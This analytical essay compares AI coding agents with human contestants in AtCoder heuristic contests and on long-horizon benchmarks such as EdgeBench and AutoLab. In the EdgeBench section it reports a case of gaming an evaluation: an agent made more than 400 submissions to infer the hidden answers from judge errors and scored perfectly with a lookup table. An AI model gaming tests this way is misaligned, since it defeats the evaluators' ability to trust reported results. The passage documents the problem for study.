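Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, works professionally in optimisation and was ranked 24th in the world in AHC contests under the name itigo. *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), a set of slides published on the day of the contest, compares six sample solutions. The simplest followed a fixed rule, always buying the best upgrade it could afford, and would have placed 680th.

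Simulated annealing alone did far better. It started from a plan with a single purchase and then changed, added, removed or swapped purchases. It also rewarded plans for having many apples along the way, with less weight as time passed. The program timed each upgrade well but was bad at choosing a line, because it could not switch to expensive machines with high output.

itigo's stronger greedy method deals with that choice directly. It tries every machine type as a target. Until it can afford the target, it buys whichever upgrade will let it do so soonest. After that it spends only on the target's line, each time choosing the upgrade that would give the most apples at the end if it bought nothing more. A longer version also tries intermediate targets, since a cheap line can pay for an expensive one.

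Beam search was also good at choosing a line, but bad at handling purchases that take a long time to produce a benefit. itigo's version kept 5,000 partial plans and merged those that contained the same upgrades in a different order. The best sample solution used beam search to find an overall plan and annealing to refine it.

| Program | Score, in millions | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | 454.9 | 680th |
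| Annealing | 828.0 | 46th |
| Stronger greedy method | 831.4 | 31st |
| Stronger greedy method, then annealing | 843.1 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844.0 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846.3 | 5th |
| yosupo, the best human | 847.7 | 2nd |
| ALE-Agent | 848.4 | 1st |

The places shown for the sample solutions are those they would have taken. The scale is logarithmic, so small differences near the top are larger than they look. On a typical input, ALE-Agent's program ended with about 10 per cent more apples than the best sample solution and about 3 per cent more than yosupo's program.

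### How the agent's program changed its plan

Like the sample solutions, ALE-Agent's program built a plan greedily and refined it by annealing, but it did both steps differently. Its greedy method had adjustable settings and some randomness, so it could produce many different starting plans. It also gave machines that were not yet running a "virtual power", valuing them as if they already produced something.

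The small example shows why this might help. If blue level 0 has no power, a first upgrade to blue level 1 adds no apples, because the machines it builds do nothing. A greedy program that scores only immediate results would never buy it. If the program counts blue level 0 as having a power of one, the same upgrade is worth 135 apples.

In the annealing step, the program made the usual small changes, such as altering one of the 500 turns or swapping two. It also made three kinds of large change, which used the greedy method to rebuild much of the plan at once. Sakana AI found that these large changes contributed significantly to the score.

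A large change can move the program from one good plan to another in one step. In the example, if the program replaces the first red upgrade with a blue one at level 0, discards the other three and chooses them again greedily, the most valuable next upgrade is always blue and the program ends with 600 apples. Annealing compares only 400 with 600, so it never has to accept the poor plans in between. Rebuilding also fits later purchases to the new beginning, whereas a small change keeps purchases that made sense only for the old plan.

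The agent also wrote a fast simulation function and stored results in tables to avoid repeating calculations, which lets a program try more plans in its two seconds.

Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC at AtCoder, said that the main difficulty was choosing which lines to invest in, both along the way and at the end. He had expected contestants to explore many overall plans quickly and then spend time on the promising ones. In his view, ALE-Agent had previously tended to choose solutions within the range that problem authors expected and did well by implementing and tuning them better than others, but this time it went beyond that range.

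But yosupo also went beyond the expected solution. Iwata said that both programs relied on large changes to escape poor plans, and attributed the agent's advantage to the more varied ways it greedily rebuilt them. The contest is therefore good evidence that an agent can find an unexpected method, but weaker evidence that it can find one people would miss.

### Whether the agent needed insight

Nochide had expected the problem to be difficult for language models. He thought a good greedy solution required insight from experiments, and that a high score would be impossible without it. After reading the agent's logs, he said that this insight was absent from them and that people were still better at the greedy part. He was impressed by the annealing method, which the agent had found after trying a vast number of promising variations.

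So Nochide may have been right about what is difficult for models but wrong that the contest required it. His greedy method has to take the whole investment into account to identify a good line. A greedy method that only supplies large changes for annealing can be less accurate. It mainly needs to produce a good plan occasionally, because annealing can reject the bad ones.

The logs do contain some general observations about the problem. The agent compared the growth of production to compound interest and noted that different initial strategies led to very different results. This is close to the difficulty Iwata described. Nochide's comment therefore seems to be about more specific insights, such as how to choose the target line, and does not mean that the agent searched without any understanding of the problem.

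### What thousands of calls contributed

ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro during the contest, or about 20 a minute in total. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the models. This was 13 times the cost per problem in the 2025 benchmark.

The agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It then competed closely with yosupo, retook the lead about two and a half hours into the contest and kept it until the end.

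Making many attempts would probably not have been enough here, although the ALE-Bench results suggested that it helps to find rare ideas. Yuksekgonul and colleagues later had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write 25,600 separate programs for AHC058. The best scored 772.4 million, which corresponds to about 1/33 of the apples that ALE-Agent's program produced. It would have placed below itigo's plain annealing.

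The same model did much better in their TTT-Discover system, which also wrote 25,600 programs but built on earlier ones and trained the model on the results. Starting from scratch, it scored 848,414,228, compared with 848,373,282 for ALE-Agent. OpenAI had released the model in August 2025, so it could not have learned solutions to AHC058 in its original training. The resulting program also used annealing with partial rebuilds of the plan, and valued upgrades by the production they would probably lead to.

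Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two additions, extra training and building on earlier programs, separately on a task of speeding up code for a graphics processor, but not on AHC058. The full system's best program ran in 1,203 microseconds, compared with 2,061 without the extra training and 5,274 without building on earlier programs. If AHC058 is similar, building on good attempts mattered more than the number of attempts.

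ALE-Agent's models did not change during the contest, but the agent wrote several programs in parallel and summarised what their results showed. It kept its best program and used the summaries in later requests to the models. Sakana AI thinks this process contributed to the win, along with the number of calls and the expert knowledge its developers had supplied, but it has not measured how much each mattered.

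### What the same rules equalise

Everyone in AHC058 had the same problem statement and four hours to write a program. The judge ran every program, including the agent's, on the same hidden inputs and under the same limits, so the agent could not use a large computer to calculate its answers. This makes the comparison of the final programs fair.

The rules did not equalise the work that went into writing the programs. The rules for the previous contest, AHC057, banned people from working together. A person had to think about one idea at a time, while ALE-Agent could have two models develop several programs at once. The rules did not limit spending either, and few contestants would spend $1,300 on a four-hour contest.

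Access to AI was also unequal. AHC057 and AHC059 restricted how contestants could use generative AI, under rules from June 2025 that presumably applied to AHC058 as well. ALE-Agent took part with AtCoder's special permission. The result therefore compares an AI agent with people whose use of AI was restricted, and does not show how the agent would do against an expert directing a similar system. AtCoder was reconsidering the restrictions, and surveyed contestants about them when they registered for AHC059.

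These differences matter for working out which task properties favour machines, though they matter little to a company that only wants the best delivery or production plan. In AHC058, the agent could spend money to run many experiments in parallel, and it received a precise score for each.

### One win in a longer record

AHC058 was ALE-Agent's first win after many entries. Its earlier results gave it a rating of 2592, which placed it 66th among active users. That is a very strong record, but an agent that could win regularly would probably have a much higher rating. The rating may also overstate its usual performance, since AtCoder's formula gives most weight to a contestant's best results.

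AHC058 seems to have suited the agent, which had many chances to meet such a problem because it entered contest after contest. The problem rewarded fast simulation and trying many kinds of changes to a plan, and programs could be compared automatically. But Nochide had thought the problem unsuitable for language models, so nobody had chosen it to make the agent look good.

The agent's developer had described some of its weaknesses in a talk in August 2025, four months earlier. Imajuku (2025), in *W&B Meetup #24 in Tokyo*, said that it needed far more attempts than people to improve a score, lacked expert knowledge, followed a fixed search procedure and could not carry experience from one contest to the next. The summaries in the December version help the agent learn within a contest, but it made 4,773 calls, so it probably still needed many attempts.

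Sakana AI drew a similar conclusion after the win, saying that AI did not yet consistently match the best people. It said it wanted to make the agent more reliable and less dependent on large numbers of calls, and it named tasks lasting several days or more as a goal. The win therefore did not resolve the weakness that Imajuku and colleagues had found on long-contest problems.

By October 2026, other systems had made progress on at least one of those problems, AHC025, a long contest on which all four models in the 2025 benchmark's four-hour test had performed at about the same mediocre level. Programs try to get as low a score as possible on each input, but the standings depend on points for how each program ranks against the others on that input. *AgentDiscover* (2026) adds up the scores themselves and reports a total of 19.2 million for its agent, about a quarter lower than the 25.9 million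 for the best of the other automated methods it tested. Ranking the methods by contest points gives the same order. However, the contest had ended in 2023, and people had long since published their solutions. A live contest lasting one to two weeks would be a better test, because the human contestants would also have time to find and refine the large changes that decided AHC058.

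## The AtCoder heuristic finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder's World Tour Finals last longer than the four-hour AHC058, and only leading contestants qualify. In July 2025, OpenAI's system lost the ten-hour heuristic final to Przemysław Dębiak. A year later, the finalists had two days and a problem the organisers chose to suit people, but OpenAI's new system won easily. This result counts against the idea that people always overtake machines once they have enough time. However, it is hard to tell what effect the extra time had, because the problem, the system and the human field had also changed.

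### Robots, groups and walls

The 2025 final had 12 human contestants and one problem. Its rules, published in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), included the same five-minute wait and final tests on fresh inputs as the 2026 rules.

The task was to bring robots on a 30 by 30 grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Before any robot moved, the program could add walls between cells and divide the robots into groups. Each command gave a direction (up, down, left or right) to either a single robot or a whole group (AtCoder, 2025). Robots could block each other.

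Luogu's *Group Commands and Wall Planning* (2025), a copy of the problem statement, gives the score for one input as

T + 100 × (d_1 + d_2 + …),

where T is the number of commands and d_k is the distance between robot k and its destination at the end. Lower is better. Leaving a robot one cell short costs as much as 100 commands, whereas moving it that last cell takes one command if nothing is in the way. A good program therefore brings every robot home and tries to keep T small.

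Group commands are the main way to reduce the number of commands. Two random cells on this grid are about 20 steps apart on average, so moving 50 robots one at a time would take about 1,000 commands. A single group command can move all 50 at once. In open space, however, the robots in a group keep their formation, while each needs to move by a different amount to reach its destination.

Walls can change the robots' relative positions when they move as a group. Suppose one robot must go two cells to the right and another, in a different row, must go four. Moving them separately takes six commands. Four group commands bring the second robot to its destination but move the first robot two cells past its own. A wall just beyond the first robot's destination would stop it there, so the same four commands would be enough for both.

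With many robots, a wall that helps one can block another that passes later. The grid has 1,740 places where a wall can go, which allows up to about 10^523 layouts. The program must also choose the groups and the commands.

### How Dębiak simplified the problem

Dębiak thought a program designing the groups, routes and walls together would be too complicated to write in ten hours, according to *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026). He put the robots into one group, sent it along a fixed route and had his program improve the layout of the walls. At the end, the program moved one by one any robots that had not arrived.

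This left a much narrower problem. If the route has L commands and robot k still has r_k steps to go when it ends, the total is roughly

L + r_1 + r_2 + …,

ignoring detours around walls. Since L is fixed, the program only has to find walls that leave the robots close to their destinations. With a route of 150 commands and 50 robots that finish one step away on average, the total would be 200 commands instead of 1,000.

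The program can also test a change to the walls quickly by replaying the route and counting the remaining steps. In this example a replay takes 7,500 robot moves, so an ordinary processor could test thousands of layouts a second. Dębiak had turned a problem with many interacting choices into one that suited step-by-step improvement.

He prefers simple solutions because he can write, test and change them quickly, and wastes less time if the idea is wrong. He recalled that other finalists covered several sheets of paper with calculations, while he had one sheet with a few doodles. He put this down to intuition from long experience, which lets him see a promising direction without consciously working through every step.

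So the decisive human contribution may have been to see which parts of the problem a program could ignore. The human role in the Hash Code experiments was similar. This contribution depended on the problem being open-ended, since a problem with only one sensible approach would have given Dębiak nothing to simplify.

He simplified partly to save coding time. Coding time constrained the machine much less, so it had less need to simplify, even though simplifying led to a better program.

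### One person overtook the machine

OpenAI's model ran without human help for the full ten hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and regained it before Dębiak overtook it near the end. The model had led for most of the contest. Dębiak finished with 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model with 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak's score was about 9.5 per cent higher.

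AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata praised Dębiak's unusual method. Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) reports Iwata's view that the AI was excellent at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity". This view fits what Dębiak's program did, but it concerns only one problem. Five months later, Iwata thought ALE-Agent had gone beyond the solutions problem authors expected in AHC058.

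Dębiak also warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest, and said it was easy to imagine a different problem on which AI would beat people by a wide margin. He thought AI had an advantage in being able to try several changes at once.

The live format may have helped him. He said that being close to the model's score had pushed him to give everything. He could also see from its score that a better result than his own was possible, which someone working alone on an old problem would not know.

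The course of the contest looks like the crossover in RE-Bench, but only one person overtook the model. The other finalists had the same ten hours and finished behind it, including terry_u16, the winner of AHC039 and the runner-up among the humans. In AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), another finalist, Shun_PI, recalled struggling with the previous year's difficult problems without finding a good approach.

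If all 13 competitors had been equally strong, the machine would have had a 15 per cent chance of finishing in the top two, so it was probably already stronger than a typical finalist. The 2025 final is good evidence that an exceptional person could still find a better approach than the machine, but weak evidence that people in general overtake machines within ten hours.

### A longer contest and a clear defeat

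AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day of the 2026 final and 08:00 on the second. The 2026 final ended at night, so its second day alone was probably about as long as the whole 2025 final.

The overnight break in the 2026 final should have helped people, because it gave them a chance to sleep and return with a new idea. Dębiak had slept only about ten hours over three days around the 2025 final. But the rule only prevented submissions during the break, so an agent that kept running overnight could have tested programs on practice inputs for another ten hours.

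The organisers had also picked a problem designed to help people succeed. Dębiak said in Understanding AI that OpenAI's system nevertheless "completely demolished human competitors". The organisers gave OpenAI a "humanity surrenders" award for each of the two divisions.

Dębiak was not among the 12 human finalists this time, but the field was still strong, with AtCoder ratings from 2904 to 3332 and an average of about 3155. It included terry_u16 and yosupo, who was the best human in AHC058. At least four of the 12 had also been finalists in 2025, including nikaj, who gave "Not letting AI win" as an aim for the contest.

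### Why score ratios do not measure skill

The size of the machine's margin is hard to judge, and dividing one raw score by another would not settle it. A scoring formula only has to rank better answers above worse ones, so a program that is twice as good in some other sense need not score twice as many points.

The AHC058 score was based on the logarithm of the number of apples, so ALE-Agent's lead over yosupo was less than 0.1 per cent in points but about 3 per cent in apples. Without a logarithm, small advantages can produce much larger differences in score in problems where production grows. If production doubles every ten turns, a program that is 30 turns ahead finishes with eight times as much.

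The apparent gap between two programs also depends on where the scale starts. On the robot problem, a program that needs 200 commands seems 10 per cent better than one that needs 220. But if every possible solution needs at least 180, the first program uses 20 more than the minimum and the second uses 40, so the first seems twice as good.

The published totals for 2025 reflect the number of commands even less directly. Fewer commands are better, yet Dębiak won with the higher total, so AtCoder must have converted the scores into points. In many AtCoder contests, a program's points on an input are proportional to the best score any contestant achieved on that input divided by the program's own score. Under this rule, the ratio between two programs' totals can depend on who else takes part.

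Suppose program A needs 100 commands on one input and 200 on another, while program B needs 200 and 100. The lowest count on each input is 100, so both programs earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. Now a third contestant solves the first input with 50 commands but does badly on the second. A's total falls to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B's to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so B leads by 25 per cent although neither program has changed.

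The choice of inputs also affects the size of a lead. In 2025 Dębiak led by 5.5 per cent in the provisional results and by 9.5 per cent in the official ones, though only the set of inputs had changed.

Even with a natural measure, such as the length of a delivery tour, the ratio between two scores would not show the ratio between the competitors' skill. The first hour of work often removes large inefficiencies, while later improvements are smaller and harder to find. Shortening a good tour by 1 per cent may therefore be much more difficult than halving a bad one.

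### What "a few more days" implies about length

A more useful measure of the 2026 result is how long people would need to match it. Dębiak guessed at least a few more days, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. If "a few" means three, his estimate implies that people would need at least five days to achieve what the system did in two. The difference in speed would be larger if the system had reached its final score well before the end.

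This estimate suggests that people could have reached the machine's score with more time, which is almost the opposite of the old argument about long tasks. In 2026, even two days were apparently too short for people to do the work that the machine had done.

People might not have won a contest lasting five days or a week, because the machine would have had the extra time too. For example, the machine might have had 100 points after two days, a score that people would have reached after five. If it could not improve further, people who reached 110 after seven days would win a week-long contest, but if it would have had 130 by the fifth day and continued to improve, they would still be behind. Dębiak's estimate is consistent with both scenarios.

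To find out which is closer to the truth, one would need each side's score over time. A leaderboard that stops when the contest ends cannot show whether people would still be improving faster than the machine after the second day, and by enough to close the gap.

### What changed between the two finals

The table lists the main differences. OpenAI gave the description of the 2026 system during the Algorithm final, and it presumably applies to the heuristic final too.

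| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | robots, groups and walls | a new problem, chosen to suit people |
| Time | ten hours in one day | two days, with no submissions overnight |
| Human field | 12 finalists, including Dębiak | 12 finalists, without Dębiak |
| OpenAI's model | comparable to o3 | comparable to GPT-5.6 |
| Test-time compute | amount unknown | amount unknown, with a small harness to increase it |
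| OpenAI's result | second, behind Dębiak | first, by a wide margin |

The model names may be misleading about how the systems differed. *AI loses in coding duel* (heise online, 2025) describes the 2025 system as comparable to o3 but specially adapted. Their ALE-Bench results suggest that neither o3-high nor o4-mini-high would beat finalists rated around 3000. OpenAI's 2025 entry must therefore have gained a lot from something else, such as additional training, a better harness or much more computing power.

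heise online also reports that all participants worked on identical hardware provided by AtCoder. This would make the comparison of the submitted programs fair, since each had to run under the same conditions. It can hardly include the computers that ran OpenAI's model while it was writing those programs. Without knowing how much computing power OpenAI used in either year, one cannot say how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from running it more.

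The change in human competitors is a less likely explanation for the result. Dębiak, the only person to beat the machine in 2025, was absent in 2026, but he thought people would need days of further work to match the 2026 score and gave no sign that he expected to be an exception.

A lucky choice of problem is also unlikely to explain the machine's win, though it might. The organisers tried to favour people, so they did not pick the problem to suit the machine. But they may have misjudged what suits people, as Nochide did when he expected AHC058 to be difficult for language models. Dębiak's program in 2025 shows that a result can depend heavily on whether a problem has a simplification that one contestant happens to see.

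Together, the finals show that ten hours or two days is not always long enough for the best people to overtake a machine, and that an open-ended problem does not guarantee that they win. A longer contest could still help people without changing the result. The 2026 system, for example, might have won by even more if the contest had lasted ten hours.

OpenAI could separate some of these explanations by giving its 2025 system two days on the 2026 problem, with the same computing power per hour as before. If that system also beat every finalist, the problem or the longer format would explain the reversal better than progress in AI. If it did badly, the newer model or its greater use of computing power would be the more likely cause. Running the new system on the 2025 problem would be less informative, because Dębiak has published his solution and it may have learned that solution in training.

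## EdgeBench and AutoLab: agents given twelve hours or more

The 2026 heuristic final did not show how much humans or machines would have gained from more time. In the summer of 2026, researchers published two benchmarks, EdgeBench and AutoLab, that give agents many hours for a single task. On EdgeBench, agents made most of their progress in the first two hours and then improved more and more slowly. On AutoLab, many agents stopped early or ran out of time. Neither benchmark has hour-by-hour human scores for comparison. A separate study of a two-week AtCoder contest has such scores, and in that contest the best people overtook the agents.

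### Twelve hours with two kinds of feedback

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, tested five models on 134 tasks. These include 39 tasks in science and machine learning, 36 software projects, 19 pieces of professional work such as legal reports, 13 tasks in formal mathematics and 8 games. The other 19 are in combinatorial optimisation, or finding a good arrangement among a huge number of possible ones, as in most score-based contests.

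Each model had three runs of 12 hours on each task. The researchers recorded an average of 57.2 hours of human effort per task, with a maximum of 320 hours.

An agent can test its work locally any number of times, as AHC contestants do with practice inputs. It can also submit to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent usually has to wait between submissions. The harness also scores the agent's current work at regular intervals, without showing the agent the result, so that the researchers can follow its progress between submissions. If the agent tries to stop early, the harness makes it continue.

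Many hours of feedback from hidden tests also give an agent time to cheat. While the researchers were developing a task on fluid flow, one agent made more than 400 submissions and worked out the hidden answers from the errors the judge reported. It then scored 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best program that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks, but acknowledge that their safeguards cannot rule out every trick.

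### The average score over time

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^b).

Here t is the time since the run began, and S(t) is the average score at that time, out of 100. S_max is the score that the curve approaches but never reaches, t_mid is the time at which the score is half of S_max, and b sets how steeply the curve rises around that time. The formula resembles the one for METR's time horizon, but in that formula t was the time a person needs for a task.

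Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and b is 1. The agent then scores 30 after 2 hours, 51 after 12 and 55 after 24, so it gains only 4 points in the last twelve hours. With b = 2, it would start more slowly, scoring 4 instead of 12 after half an hour, but it would reach 58 after 12 hours.

Growth in the measured scores slows in the same way. All five models had reached about 70 per cent or more of their 12-hour scores after two hours.

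| Model | All tasks, 2 hours | All tasks, 6 hours | All tasks, 12 hours | Optimisation, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 27.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 21.5 |

To explain the shape, Zhu and colleagues treat a task as many small parts, where finishing one part makes others easier. For example, once a first version of a program works, the agent can find out what slows it down. The speed of progress then depends on the share of the task already done multiplied by the share still left. Progress is slow at first, because the agent has little to build on, and again at the end, because little remains. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, which is why the curve depends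 on ratios of time.

Three other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the fit does not establish this explanation.

Every curve of this form flattens, so a good fit does not prove that the agents were approaching a real limit. Zhu and colleagues say that S_max need not be an absolute upper bound. Longer runs are better evidence. They ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and the same kind of curve accounted for at least 99.3 per cent of the variation in each average. So on average, the agents kept improving after the first day, but without a late surge.

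The limit on an agent's resources may still have lowered scores on the longest tasks. For each of 289 software and security tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. This number was higher for tasks that take people longer. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can make agents look worse at them than they are.

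### Plateaus and jumps on single tasks

A contest like the heuristic final has only one problem, and progress on one problem can look very different from average progress over many. Suppose an agent works on four tasks and goes from 0 to 40 points on each in a single jump, after 1, 3, 8 and 20 hours. Its average score is 10 after one hour, 20 after three, 30 after eight and 40 after twenty, but its score on the last task stays at 0 until hour 20. With many more tasks, the steps in the average become too small to see, and progress looks steady but slowing.

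A run by GPT-5.5 shows such jumps. The agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After four hours its best score was about 52. In the next hour it concentrated on the motion of the two black holes, the most heavily weighted part of the score, and reached 59.7. It finished with 67.0.

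The average curve therefore cannot be used to predict when an agent will get stuck on a particular contest problem, or whether it will start making progress again. OpenAI's system also got stuck in the 2026 algorithm final, where it solved problem D only after hours of failed attempts.

### The optimisation tasks

The three strongest models had their lowest averages on the optimisation tasks. This does not show that optimisation is what they do worst, because each task has its own scoring scale and the researchers chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum.

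Scores also varied widely within the group. In one task, the program plans routes for delivery vehicles that must reach each customer within a set period. Every model averaged more than 70, and GPT-5.5 averaged 90.8. In another, a forklift has to store goods that arrive in random order and then send them out in sequence, moving as little as possible. No model averaged more than 12.6.

Both are routing problems with no easily computed best answer, and the agents had 12 hours and an automatic score for each. Task length and the need for heuristics therefore explain little of the gap. Part of it may come from the scoring, since delivery scores are relative to the best known solutions. Familiarity probably also contributes, because researchers have published methods for the delivery problem for decades, while the forklift problem is much less standard.

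One EdgeBench task closely resembles AHC058, the contest about machines that make machines. Given 12 hours, three times as long as the contestants had, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 50.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 averaged 33.6. GPT-5.5's runs had a standard deviation of 15.9, so its result was not dependable even with the extra time. The 100-point scale does not correspond to AtCoder ranks, so these runs cannot be compared with ALE-Agent's win.

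### One long run or six short ones

An agent's best score can rise with more attempts even if the agent isn't learning. Zhu and colleagues tested for learning by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked for 12 hours without a break and kept its files and its record of earlier feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

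RE-Bench filled its long agent budgets by combining short runs. This may therefore have put agents at a disadvantage, unless the agents of 2024 were much worse than Claude Opus 4.8 at using one long run.

An agent may do worse on a long run if it forgets what it has learned. The researchers compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, one with a context window of a million tokens and the other with 200,000. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve. The gap should have widened if forgetting had become a greater handicap as the runs went on. Both versions could also store notes and files, which probably helped the one with the smaller window.

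Zhu and colleagues also estimate that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They measure it by the points a model gains in its first two hours on 18 tasks where all the models begin with about 7 points. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best, though not all of these models submitted more often.

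The estimate is weak evidence about the later hours of a run. A model could gain twice as many points in two hours and still level off just as early. The doubling also has to end on these tasks, because scores cannot exceed 100.

### AutoLab and the use of time

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) sets 36 tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. An agent can stop whenever it likes, so using the available time well is part of the test. Each task gives the agent a working but far from optimal program. Fifteen tasks are about speeding up ordinary software, ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve code for graphics processors.

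For tasks about speed, the score depends on the logarithm of the improvement. If the original program takes time B, a reference program written by a person takes R, and the agent's program takes m, the score is

½ × log(B/m) / log(B/R),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Matching the reference earns 0.5. In one two-hour task, the original program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. A program that takes 50 milliseconds scores 0.67, and one that takes 18 scores 0.93. Some other tasks use a linear scale on which the reference earns 1.

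Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 over all the tasks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 0.46 and GPT-5.4 at 0.36. On the tasks about ordinary software, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.67, so its programs were typically faster than the reference. The reference shows a speed that a person could reach, but not what a strong programmer would achieve in the same few hours.

On the task with the 750-millisecond program, Claude Opus 4.6 changed and timed the code 44 times in about 40 minutes, cutting its running time to 18 milliseconds. Several other models levelled off between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ran the timing script once and soon stopped. Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a faster program than the one it submitted because it wrongly classified the faster one as breaking the rules.

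The 11 main models scored zero in 302 runs, about a quarter of their total. The researchers read all 302 and found that poor use of time was a common cause. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, with most of their time left. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead spent so long reasoning before each action that 9 of its 12 runs on the graphics-processor tasks reached the time limit with fewer than ten actions. On one puzzle, all three of Kimi K2.6's runs ended the same way.

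Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts a model's final score better than the quality of its first attempt does. The evidence is mostly a correlation, and persistence could be a result of doing well rather than a cause, since an agent with more good ideas has more reason to continue.

Their comparison of harnesses is a better test. On 25 of the tasks, they tried a harness that instructed the agent not to submit its first working version and to keep improving it until much of the time had been used. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 with this harness and 0.21 with a simpler one, though this harness cost about five times as much to run. Two smaller models improved by 0.13 and 0.20 compared with the standard harness. So a few sentences of instructions could change some models' tendency to stop early.

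But GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower with the instructions to persist than with the standard harness. Xu and colleagues had attributed its low ranking mainly to stopping early, and this result suggests that something else also held it back. On 14 EdgeBench tasks, where the harness already prevents early stopping, GPT-5.4's score rose from 26.1 to 31.8 when it had to set itself a goal and keep working until it had checked the result. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 42.6 to 43.1. GPT-5.5 may have needed less help organising a long run, but with three runs per task, the difference could be due to chance.

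### The missing human curve

Neither benchmark can show whether people or agents score higher after a given number of hours. Zhu and colleagues recorded how much work the EdgeBench tasks take people, but not how people's scores rise during that work. If an agent has 51 points after 12 hours, the published data are compatible with a person who has 30 points after 12 hours and 70 after 57, but also with one who has 10 and 45 at those times.

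In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) generally draws agents' scores as levelling off sooner than people's. METR considers this accurate for most tasks today, citing RE-Bench, but says it could change. It adds that comparing agents with people requires a common unit, such as dollars, because the cost of an hour of an agent's time can vary widely with how much computing power it uses.

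*Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plots human scores on AHC014, a two-week AtCoder contest problem from 2022. The problem starts with dots on a grid. The program repeatedly picks three dots and an empty point that together form a rectangle, adds a dot at that point and draws the rectangle. Dots far from the centre are worth more. The paper compares five 24-hour runs each by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 with the recorded scores of the top 10 and top 50 contestants.

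Instead of comparing raw scores, they measured how often one side's best result at a given time beats the other's. This measure can also test whether an agent is doing more than making repeated attempts. If one run makes j independent attempts and another makes k, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first run wins with probability j/(j + k). A run with twice as many attempts wins two times out of three, which is a lead of about 120 points on a rating scale like the one Codeforces uses. An agent that only made independent attempts would therefore gain about 120 points each time its working time doubled.

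The agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but their gains had slowed by the end of the day. The human contestants improved more slowly at first, then gained more than 120 points per doubling and finished far ahead of the agents.

This seems to conflict with EdgeBench, where continuous work beat restarts. Both results could hold if an agent learns a lot early in a run and then keeps refining an approach that has little room for improvement. A fresh start might then help more than another small change. The two studies also used different tasks, so the conflicting results may be due to AHC014.

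The human lead on AHC014 is good evidence that the best people could still make better use of two weeks than these agents could of one day, especially since the models may have seen published solutions in training. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because Mang and colleagues chose the contestants by their final rank, which favours people who improved late, but counted every agent run. The agents also stopped after 24 hours, so nobody knows whether they would have found a new approach on the third or tenth day.

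Zhu and colleagues also object that the human curve may cover only the early part of a longer S-shape, so people might level off too, but later.

The result is compatible with the machine's win in the July 2026 final, which lasted two days instead of two weeks and involved a newer system than either of these agents.

### Twenty years of running a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) compares people with agents on a long task. Each player runs an invented football club for 20 game years. The game pauses between 340 and 400 times for decisions about transfers, contracts, line-ups and investment. The final score combines the club's titles, financial growth and squad value.

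Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score of the 15 models, at 90.94. Six people also played. The best of them scored 74.64, which would have placed 13th among the models, and the second scored 59.95. The other four lost their jobs before the end and scored less than 6.

This is very weak evidence about how people compare with machines. None of the six players had played the game before, and each played once, in the same generated world. The models' scores are averages over three worlds, and four models' scores differed by more than 20 points between worlds. The best player spent ten hours on the game, about a minute and a half per decision. Someone with a few games' practice might do much better. Wang and colleagues say the players' reports are not evidence of how people and models rank.

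The comparison among the models is more useful because it shows that a short test can mislead. In one world, the models' ranking after five game years was almost unrelated to their final ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th.

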